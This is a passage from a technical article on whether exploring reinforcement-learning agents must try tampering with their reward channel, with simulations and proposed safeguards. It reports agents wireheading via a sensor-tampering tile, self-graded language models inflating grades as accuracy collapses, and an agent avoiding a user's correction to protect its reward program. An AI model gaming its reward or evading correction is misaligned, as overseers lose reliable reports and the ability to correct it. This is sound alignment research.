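Another commenter objected that the result concerns agents that must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People, the commenter argued, know that this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The lemma does depend on the agent's hypotheses including worlds that change without warning. An agent that excludes those worlds doesn't have to account for any $\nu_n$, but it also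 has no guarantee if the world does change.

Cohen argues in the thread that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted entity. The paper presents such an agent, Mentee, which is guaranteed only to do at least as well as its mentor in the long run. Rohin Shah, in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that an agent can't explore without any violations unless a mentor already knows how to avoid them. But he thought that an agent with a good model of the world could do some exploration safely without a mentor, by exploring where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing irreversible will happen, as people do when they try an unfamiliar food. An agent that followed this rule would leave its reward channel alone if it thought tampering might ruin it, and would try tampering if it was confident that a failure would be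 harmless.

A later commenter asked whether there is any useful guarantee weaker than these that doesn't lead back to maximising expected value. Cohen could suggest only Mentee's guarantee. The commenter found it hard to avoid maximising expected value, because looking for strategies that do well on average over a range of plausible environments amounts to the same thing. The commenter suggested comparing the agent only with a restricted class of policies, excluding any that simply encode the best answer.

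## What do simulations of such agents show?

No computer can run the agents in these theorems, because they plan exactly over an infinite future and many of them weigh every computable environment. Researchers have simulated reduced versions in small grids. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and are early work. Only one experiment lets the agent tamper with its reward, and its published results cover the Bayes-optimal agent, not Thompson sampling.

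### Searching a maze for reward

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presented software that runs such agents in a web browser. Aslanides used the same software and much the same test in a follow-up, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), written with Leike and Hutter, two of the theory's originators.

The agent starts in the top left corner of a 10 × 10 maze. One open cell holds a dispenser, which looks like any other open cell but gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. A step on an ordinary cell gives a reward of −1. The agent knows the maze's layout and how the dispenser works, but not the dispenser's location, so it has one hypothesis for each open cell, all with equal prior probability. The discount factor is 0.99, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

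The agent chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that look promising. The simulation differs from the theory in several ways.

| | Theory | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | any countable class that contains the truth | at most 100, including the truth |
| Planning | exact, over the whole future | typically 600 simulated futures, 6 steps deep |
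| Time spent on one draw | an effective horizon, with $\varepsilon_t$ tending to zero | the planning depth |
| Length of a run | infinite | typically 200 steps |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the next six steps have 5.9% of the total discount weight. A six-step block therefore corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.94 that never shrinks, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Thompson sampling did much worse than the Bayes-optimal agent. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides gives two reasons. The first is that the agent walks to the cell where its sampled hypothesis puts the dispenser and waits there until the block ends, which in the thesis takes 10 to 15 steps. Four steps would be enough to test the cell, because a real dispenser gives no reward four times in a row with probability $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%. In the remaining steps, the agent loses reward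 and learns almost nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving, because each failure makes it more likely that the dispenser is in a cell it hasn't visited.

The other reason is the short planning depth. If the drawn hypothesis puts the dispenser more than six steps away, the search finds no plan that reaches it, and the agent does nothing useful. In a 10 × 10 grid without walls, only 28 of the 100 cells are within six steps of the corner, so 72% of first draws would be out of reach. A deeper search would help, but the planning depth also sets the block length, so the agent would wait longer on wrong cells. Aslanides knew of no good compromise and remarked that the maze seemed almost designed to frustrate Thompson sampling.

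The agent in the theory plans exactly, so it would have no difficulty walking to a distant cell, but commitment would be an even bigger problem than in the simulation. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first block would last 459 steps, more than twice the length of a run, so an agent with a wrong first draw would probably still be waiting on an empty cell when the run ended.

Part of the gap arises because the experiment measures planning effort by the number of simulated futures, not by computing time. Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis at a time, so each simulated future takes much less computation than it does for the Bayes-optimal agent. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a planning depth of 10, the gap narrowed, but Thompson sampling still performed worse.

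Aslanides also compared Thompson sampling with Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action seems after each observation. The Q-learning agent acted at random 5% of the time and otherwise took the action that looked best. It rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. Thompson sampling did better, but it had a large advantage because it knew the maze. The Q-learning agent saw only which neighbouring cells were walls, so it couldn't tell apart places with the same walls around them.

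Another result suggests caution about all these rankings. Two agents that seek improbable percepts, whatever their reward, earned more than the Bayes-optimal agent. They did well because the dispenser was the only source of randomness in the maze, so once they found it they stayed there. Aslanides had expected no other agent to earn more than the Bayes-optimal one. Giving its planner 2,000 simulated futures instead of 600 produced a similar result, and Aslanides did not resolve the question. The approximate planner may be the cause. But every run also used the same maze with the dispenser in the same place. Bayes-optimality concerns average reward over all the hypotheses, so even a perfect Bayes-optimal agent can earn less than another agent in one particular maze.

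### The tampering tile

In one demonstration, Aslanides added a cell where the agent can alter its own sensors. Once it does, its reward at every step is the largest number the program can safely store, about $9\times10^{15}$. The Bayes-optimal agent searched for the dispenser as usual until that cell came within its six-step planning depth, then went straight to it. Afterwards all actions gave the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

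Aslanides reports no run of Thompson sampling on this tile, but a Thompson agent would probably have behaved like the Bayes-optimal agent. The Bayes-optimal agent headed for the tile before it had ever stepped on it, so its model must already have predicted the reward there. If every hypothesis makes that prediction, going to the tile is the best plan whichever hypothesis a Thompson agent draws, as long as the tile is within reach of its planner. The agent would then go there for the predicted reward, not because Thompson sampling forces it to test the tile.

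The tampered reward is also so large that the demonstration is a weak test of how agents handle doubt. On a scale where the tampered reward is 1, the dispenser's average of 75 is about $8\times10^{-15}$. By the earlier formula for a one-step test, a Bayes-optimal agent would try the cell even if it gave the tampering hypothesis a one-in-a-trillion probability. The two agents behave differently only when honest work already yields a high reward, as in the example where it yields 0.7 and tampering yields 1, and none of these simulations covers that case.

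### Thompson sampling against information seekers

Cohen and colleagues (2019) used the same software to compare Thompson sampling with BayesExp and Inq, the two agents that explore to gain information. They again used a single dispenser, a planning depth of six and 50 runs for each agent. The commands for the experiments, listed on the demo page *Roger the robot :)*, set each run to 200 steps.

On 10 × 10 grids the three agents performed about equally well. On 20 × 20 grids Thompson sampling did worse than BayesExp and Inq, which still performed about equally. Cohen and colleagues think this is because a Thompson agent acts at random when it draws a dispenser beyond its planning depth, while the information seekers always have a reason to visit new cells. Consistent with this, only 28 of the 400 cells in a 20 × 20 grid without walls are within six steps of the starting corner, so the agent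 could find a plan for only 7% of first draws.

This result isn't evidence about which agent has the better guarantee. An exact planner would remove the handicap, and 200 steps are too few to test a statement about the limit. In that time, an agent can visit at most about half of the larger grid. The approximation also changes Inq, which in theory considers expeditions of every length but here can't plan one longer than six steps.

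### A grid with permanent traps

Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper has the experiment closest to the dangers the theory predicts. It adds traps to a 10 × 10 grid, and an agent that enters one receives a reward of −30 at every later step. Each cell holds a trap with probability 0.2, and the same probability applies to dispensers. Dispensers are at least five moves from the start and give a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The planner again looked six steps ahead, but with 1,200 simulated futures.

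Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explored until they fell into traps. The published averages cover 20 runs with one random seed, and Cohen and colleagues report similar results for several other seeds.

By a rough calculation, an agent that walks onto new cells in these grids without regard to the risk has only about a 20% chance of finding a dispenser before it hits a trap. It has to enter at least four new cells before it can reach a dispenser, and it survives them with probability $0.8^4$, or about 0.41. After that, each new cell is as likely to hold a trap as a dispenser, which halves its chance. If it keeps exploring after it finds a dispenser, it still risks hitting a trap.

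The agents' prior gave each cell an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Each hypothesis a Thompson agent draws is a complete map of the unexplored cells. The agent avoids the traps on that map and walks to a dispenser on it, but the real cell may be a trap. The risk that a cell is a trap affects the agent's behaviour only when the map it draws has a trap there.

A Bayes-optimal agent with this prior would have a strong reason to stand still. Once it sees that a neighbouring cell isn't a wall, it assigns probability 1/3 to a trap there, and the loss of 30 per step in a trap far outweighs a gain of at most 1. Aslanides had already shown such caution in a maze that contained no traps. Under the agent's prior, the cells next to the start were probably traps, so the Bayes-optimal agent stood in its corner for the whole run and never earned a positive reward.

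Cohen and colleagues also ran Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents. Its advantage over those three agents came from the mentor's knowledge of the traps, which they didn't have.

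The trap experiment agrees with the theorem that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated, but it doesn't test the theorem. The three agents plan only six steps ahead, so none has its theoretical guarantee. The prior also covers a continuum of possibilities for each cell, while the convergence theorem for Thompson sampling needs a countable class of environments. The experiment does show that the danger isn't confined to the distant future, since exploration is soon fatal in a grid where a fifth of the cells are traps.

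### Do trained learners find tampering?

The theory assumes an agent that works out the best policy for each hypothesis and follows it. Most practical learners instead adjust a neural network a little at a time, so they may never find a tampering plan even when it is optimal. Two recent studies examine whether learners find such plans. Neither uses Thompson sampling or a universal class of hypotheses, and in both, tampering takes a single simple act that the learner can easily discover by chance.

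Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a limit on the reward makes tampering harmless. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which gives a reward of up to 1. It also has three needs, for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. The sum of their squares is the drive $D$, and at each step the agent receives an extra reward equal to the fall in $D$. Over $T$ steps, the undiscounted total is

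$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75,$$

so no policy can get more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode.

The tampering action sets all three needs to zero. The agent can gain 0.75 by pressing it at the first step, but repeated presses add very little. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step, $D$ rises from 0 to about 0.012 in the ten steps after a press. The agent loses that amount, and the next press only restores it. The best plan is therefore to press once or twice and also reach the goal. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found such a plan worth at least 1.46, about twice what any policy can get without reaching the goal.

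The learners didn't find that plan. They used PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected. With the tampering action available, only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action available and 20 of 20 without it.

These learners behaved almost randomly, so it would be too simple to say that they chose tampering over the task. In the four main settings, they took the tampering action on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a policy that picks randomly among the seven actions. This was enough to keep their needs low, and Metoyer describes PPO as having failed to learn the task. An agent with the convergence guarantee would do better if its hypotheses included the game, because it would approach the best plan, which is to tamper briefly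 and then fetch the key. A small penalty for tampering also helped the trained learners. In one setting, 1 of 20 runs solved the task with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

In this game, an analysis of the optimal policy would have predicted almost no harm from tampering, but the harm was nearly total. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a case where the learner's behaviour is much closer to what the theory predicts. They first prove that if a manipulating action always gives a reward of 1, and actions aimed at the task give at most $r<1$ on average, then every optimal policy takes the manipulating action at every step, because each task action loses at least $1-r$ in expected reward.

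They then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of quality. Any difference between the two conditions must therefore come from using the model's own grade as its reward.

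On summaries, the self-rewarded models graded themselves about 0.92 higher than their measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 for a model trained only on external grades. But the gap was already about 0.55 when the models' own grades had no effect on reward, so linking grades to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. The models' overconfidence probably made high grades common from the start, in which case training only had to make them more common.

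Once a model gives itself full marks, the quality of its answer no longer affects its reward, and the lemma doesn't determine whether it still tries to do the task well. Llama mostly abandoned the task. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting point out that they tested only two fairly small models and a very simple form of tampering, and that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly.

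## Can the agent be kept from trying?

The argument that a Thompson agent must try tampering has four premises: tampering is the best plan under some hypothesis with positive weight, the agent compares plans by received reward, it does its own exploring, and its guarantee covers every environment in its class. Designers can drop any of these, but each choice has a drawback. Several proposals remove the agent's reason to keep tampering but still leave it a reason to try.

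### Leaving tampering out of the prior

Designers could give a prior probability of zero to every hypothesis under which tampering increases reward. The results of Cohen and colleagues apply only to an agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment", so their lemma doesn't imply that an agent with this restricted prior must try tampering with its reward channel.

If tampering really does increase reward, the true environment is now outside the class, and the agent's shortfall never vanishes. The designers want that shortfall, but the convergence proof divides by the prior probability of the true environment, which is zero here, so the agent also loses the guarantee that it will learn its ordinary job.

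Designers can fix most of this problem if a program can recognise the tampering act $A$ in the agent's history. They can change every hypothesis so that it gives reward 0 for ever once the agent has done $A$. Changing them all avoids having to identify which hypotheses reward $A$, which is impossible in general because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever does so. As long as honest work yields some reward, no optimal policy now includes $A$. Let $\mu'$ be the changed version of the true environment $\mu$. The agent never does $A$, so its histories have the same probabilities in $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The theorem applies to $\mu'$, so the agent's value at its resampling steps approaches the best that any policy without $A$ can get.

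The hard part is writing down $A$. Designers may list every command that writes to the reward's memory cell but forget that the agent could persuade a supervisor to type one. The agent tests that route just as it would have tested the others. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who present a platform for tampering experiments in *REALab*, admit that tampering is tricky to define precisely even though particular cases seem clear. Their example is a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. It's hard to say which of the assistant's recommendations was the tampering act.

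### Goals that depend on more than reward

Designers could instead keep the hypotheses and change what the agent maximises. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function of the whole interaction history. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$, waiting one more step is always better.

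If the agent maximises a utility function over histories, its percepts need not contain a reward, so there may be no reward channel to tamper with, but the utility still depends on observations. If the function counts the cakes a robot sees, a picture of a cake taped to the camera is worth as much as a real cake, and a Thompson agent tests hypotheses under which the picture stays in place. The function could assign 0 to every history that contains such an act, but the designers would again need a list of those acts.

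Wyeth and Hutter consider convergence guarantees difficult to prove in this setting. The plain shortfall isn't even a useful measure here, because it tends to zero for every policy, including useless ones. With finitely many actions and percepts, continuity implies that for any positive amount, such as 0.001, there is a step after which nothing the agent does can change the utility by more than that amount. The usual definition of value avoids this problem by dividing by the remaining discount weight, and a general utility would need some similar rescaling.

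Hibbard goes further and bases utility on the inferred state of the world. The agent infers the model that best explains its history, then computes utility from that model's internal state. In one of his two examples, a hidden variable takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the next value. It can watch the variable or switch on a delusion box that shows it whatever it likes. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the box on, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it has no reason to keep using the box.

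Hibbard's agent may still try the box. It begins with a training period in which it learns how its world works, including the box, and Hibbard accepts that agents may experiment with it. His argument has other limits. Designers must describe the variable they care about before the agent has a model in which to look for it, so the method doesn't work in arbitrary environments. If the world is deterministic, an agent that has learnt it perfectly also loses nothing when it stops observing it.

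Thompson sampling adds another problem, because it draws a model at random instead of using the most probable one. Let $\rho$ be a model in which the box really sets the hidden variable while it is on, and the variable returns to its normal course when the box is off. The true model $\mu$ and $\rho$ predict the same observations, whatever the agent does. But under $\rho$, the agent can make every guess right by using the box, for a value of 1 instead of 0.875. If $\rho$ takes ten more bits to write down than $\mu$, its weight stays at about a thousandth of the weight of $\mu$. The agent then never stops using the box in roughly one block in a thousand.

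No observation can count against $\rho$, whereas a failed attempt is evidence against an ordinary tampering hypothesis. The convergence proof uses the fact that two environments with similar predictions about percepts also give a policy similar values. This holds when value is defined by received reward, which is part of the percept, but can fail when the goal is about hidden facts.

### Feedback from another place

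The same gap explains why an agent can't in general correct a corrupt reward from the reward signal alone. The mirror-image argument described earlier allowed every kind of corruption. In the same 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove a second negative result under much milder assumptions, namely that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. This result concerns a Bayesian agent that pursues the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence.

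Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent knows that at most two are corrupt. After visiting all of them, it settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, say the one that shows 1. But its class includes an environment in which that state is truly worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is truly worth 1. Only those two states are corrupt there, and the observations are the same, so even an agent that wants the true reward can't learn what it is. In that environment the agent gets 0.1 per step when it could get 1, so its average regret is 0.9.

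In this example, each state provides evidence only about its own reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another. For example, a supervisor might assess a described situation, or the agent might read stories about what people value. Suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback the agent receives in them. If the agent can learn about a state from more than $2q$ states, a majority of the reports must be right. One report from a state known to give uncorrupted feedback is also enough. If every state meets one of these conditions, an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's average regret tends to zero.

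For a Thompson agent, this restores the link between percepts and the goal. If a robot samples the hypothesis that its reward in the shower is genuine, reports from the kitchen and the hall can refute it. But the remedy doesn't stop the robot from trying the shower. The learning policy in the proof wanders at random until it has visited every state, which is safe only because the theorem assumes there are no traps. With 10 states, 4 actions and at most 5 steps on average between any two states, the bound on the learning time is about 21 billion steps.

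Decoupling also requires feedback to remain accurate in most states. In REALab, all feedback reaches the agent through physical objects that it can move. For example, the reward may be the distance between two blocks. Pushing one block gives a false reading until the system next writes a value, but pushing the other shifts all later readings too. The second kind of push therefore corrupts the feedback in every state the agent visits afterwards. The reports then agree with one another but are all wrong, so a majority vote also gives a wrong value.

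### Checking the evidence before acting

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about a utility function the agent doesn't know. On its own this doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because the agent can choose its evidence. Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that values a loss at −1 and 1/3 to one that values it at 1. Both value a neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the evidence points to the second function, under which the loss is worth 1. The agent therefore prefers this plan, as a plain reward maximiser would.

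Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's choice of actions. An action is allowed only if, for every state $s$ it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

Here $B$ is the probability the agent assigns to receiving $r$ in $s$, and $C$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, $B(1\mid s)$ is 1 but $C(1\mid s)$ is 1/3, so the agent is not allowed to bring this about. A loss without tampering passes the check.

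Under this condition, the agent can't expect its evidence to favour one utility function over another. On average, the posterior probability of each function $u$ equals its present probability $C(u)$. The value of an action $a$ then reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

and received reward drops out. An honest loss is worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

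Designers don't have to list the tampering acts, but they do need $B$ and $C$ to agree wherever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest fitting $C$ to a few states where the sensor is known to be intact. In a simulation with 20 states, two such states were enough, and under most settings every allowed action left the sensor intact. However, the theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The check also allows some tampering. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes because the expected reward is already 0.

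A Thompson agent would have to check its plan against all the utility functions, even though it plans for only one. If it draws the second utility function and computes $C$ from that one alone, $C(1\mid s)$ becomes 1 after a loss, and the fixed sensor passes the check. The agent may also damage the sensor by mistake if it takes $B$ from its drawn hypothesis. For example, if it draws a hypothesis in which opening the sensor's casing improves its chess and doesn't affect the signal, the plan to open the casing passes the check, whatever opening it really does.

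### Removing the motive

Everitt and colleagues (2021) use causal diagrams to look for designs in which no causal path runs from the agent's actions through the reward program to the quantity the agent maximises. In the simplest design, the agent scores imagined futures with its current reward program, even if the program would be different in those futures. The agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting the program to give more reward.

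This design has two versions, which behave differently in the grid with rocks and diamonds. If the agent considers that a changed program would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the present one. It therefore avoids the user who would correct the program, and collects rocks. If the agent plans as though the present program would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to protect or change the program. It lets the user correct the program and collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

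Other designs treat the user's corrections as information about the intended reward, or maximise reward according to the program that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. These agents still have an incentive to gather information, and the paper warns that one might interrogate its user by force. To deal with faked camera images, the paper develops Hibbard's idea and has the reward program evaluate the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations.

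The diagrams can show that a motive is absent, but only under assumptions about which arrows are missing. One assumption is that the contents of the reward program don't affect the rest of the world. This would be false if other agents could inspect the program and cooperated only with agents that had suitable goals. Changing the program might then lead to outcomes that score higher even under the current program.

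For most agents it may be enough that the arrow is unlikely to exist, but a Thompson agent acts on every hypothesis, so the arrow has to be missing from all of them, not just from the true environment. If hypotheses in which rewriting the program wins cooperation have a total weight of 0.001, the agent rewrites its reward program after about 1,000 draws on average. The design removes the most obvious reason to tamper, but removing the others requires a restricted prior.

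### Leaving exploration to a mentor

At each step, Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee either follows the Bayes-optimal policy or lets its mentor choose the action. It defers to the mentor with probability

$$\beta(h_{<t})=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

$G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee, $k$ steps ago, expected to gain about the environment and the mentor's policy by following the mentor for $m$ steps. The rule includes earlier steps so that a mentor who starts an informative stretch has a good chance of finishing it. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks for help, and the weights add up to 1, so $\beta$ never exceeds 1. If $\eta=1$ and Mentee has for some time expected to gain 0.08 bits, whatever the length of the stretch, it defers on about 5% of steps.

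Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems for discount functions with a bounded effective horizon, such as geometric discounting. With probability 1, the chance of deferring tends to zero, and Mentee's value in the long run is at least the mentor's:

$$\beta(h_{<t})\to0,\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\big]\ge0.$$

The proof of the first theorem, like BayesExp's guarantee, relies on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. Suppose the term for some length $m$ exceeded a fixed $\varepsilon$ infinitely often. Each time, Mentee would expect to gain at least $m\varepsilon/\eta$ in information from the mentor, and would let the mentor finish the stretch with probability at least $\varepsilon^m$. Its expected information gain over its lifetime would then be infinite, which is impossible.

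Suppose, for example, that Mentee starts with 20 bits of uncertainty, $\eta$ is 1, and the true environment and the mentor's true policy together have a prior probability of 0.01. The argument then implies that the term for $m=1$ exceeds 0.1 on at most 100,000 steps on average.

The second theorem follows because Mentee's predictions eventually become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's. If the mentor's policy earned more reward, Mentee would predict this and switch to a policy at least as good as the mentor's.

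If the mentor never tampers, Mentee never explores by tampering. The mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complex and unfamiliar.

But they guarantee only that exploration is safe. They warn that Mentee may generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting its beliefs. It may also tamper while exploiting. With a discount factor of 0.999, the Bayes-optimal agent in the earlier example tampered at once, and Mentee would do the same on its first step without the mentor. The theorems allow this because they compare received rewards, and successful tampering yields more reward than an honest mentor receives.

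### An advisor for a Thompson agent

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) applies a similar idea to Thompson sampling. The paper begins with a case in which no agent can do well alone. One action gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, but an advisor who does can settle the choice.

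The agent has finitely many hypotheses, each of which describes an MDP with finitely many states and how the advisor behaves in it. The reward for each state is known and is the same under every hypothesis. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the policy that is optimal under it for a block of $T$ steps. If, under some remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take the next action, the agent lets the advisor act instead. The agent also discards every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

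Under every hypothesis, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability above some $\varepsilon$. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe.

In this form of the tampering example, working gives 0.7, and tampering leads to a state worth either 1 or 0. Suppose the probability that it is worth 1 is 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.001. When the agent draws the hypothesis that the state is worth 1, it wants to tamper. Under the other hypothesis the advisor would never tamper, so the agent delegates, and the advisor works.

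Under the tampering hypothesis, the advisor would tamper more than a tenth of the time, so each honest action by the advisor cuts the hypothesis's odds by at least a tenth. After at most 22 delegations, the hypothesis falls below the threshold and the agent discards it without ever having tampered.

This works because the agent assumes that its advisor would tamper if tampering brought more reward. If tampering does bring more reward, an honest advisor violates the second condition, and the agent discards the true hypothesis. The designers may be happy with the result, but they have again given up a guarantee, in this case Kosoy's.

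When the conditions hold, the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The number of delegations is typically at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten and the bound on delegations rises by the same factor. The designers must choose $T$ and $\eta$ in advance for a particular discount factor. Cohen and colleagues say they couldn't use this approach for Mentee, because their environments don't have a finite set of states.

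### Settling for caution

Designers may also give up asymptotic optimality without using a mentor. A Bayes-optimal agent may still tamper for the same reason as Mentee, so a pessimistic agent is more reliable here. Cohen and colleagues' survey of safe exploration includes methods that maximise the lowest expected reward over a range of plausible environments. For example, an agent could consider every hypothesis with probability above 0.001 and rate each policy by its lowest value under any of them.

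In the tampering example, a failed attempt gives 0 for one step and then 0.7 again, which is worth $0.7\gamma$. This is below 0.7 for every discount factor, so the agent keeps working, even if it is 99% sure that tampering would increase its reward. Honest work doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, so the agent may never tamper, and nobody has to list the forbidden acts.

The agent treats every other untried act the same way. Suppose a new, legitimate method would give a reward of 0.9, but under a hypothesis with probability 0.01 it gives 0. The agent never tries it and loses 0.2 per step forever. It cannot distinguish using a better tool from hacking its reward channel, since both are untried acts that might raise its reward.

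The threshold also matters a great deal. In a class of all computable environments, there is some hypothesis under which even ordinary work becomes disastrous starting tomorrow. If the true hypothesis has nearly all the weight and this one is 12 bits longer, its probability is about 1/4,096 and the agent ignores it. If it is only 9 bits longer, its probability is about 1/512, and the agent judges honest work to be as dangerous as anything else.

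Wyeth and Hutter study a different kind of pessimism, about hypotheses that may stop making predictions. That stopping point can be interpreted as the agent's death, or as a point after which anything might happen and the agent assumes the worst.

Their example has a safe action that gives reward 1 and a risky action that gives reward 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the end means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always playing safe is worth 1. But if 1 is the lowest possible reward, the pessimist assumes it will keep receiving at least 1 after the end, so it values the risky policy at 4/3 and takes the risk. When 0 is a possible reward, treating the end as death and assuming the lowest reward afterwards give the same values.

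This kind of pessimism wouldn't prevent tampering, because a tampering hypothesis can predict a reward of 1 for ever without any gap. Wyeth and Hutter also say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

Kosoy's check resembles the first kind of pessimism, since a single remaining hypothesis is enough to stop the agent from taking an action. But Kosoy's agent then watches its advisor. If the advisor uses the new method even once, this refutes every hypothesis under which the advisor would never use it, and the agent can use the method too. A pessimist without an advisor gets no such evidence and may never learn that the method is safe.
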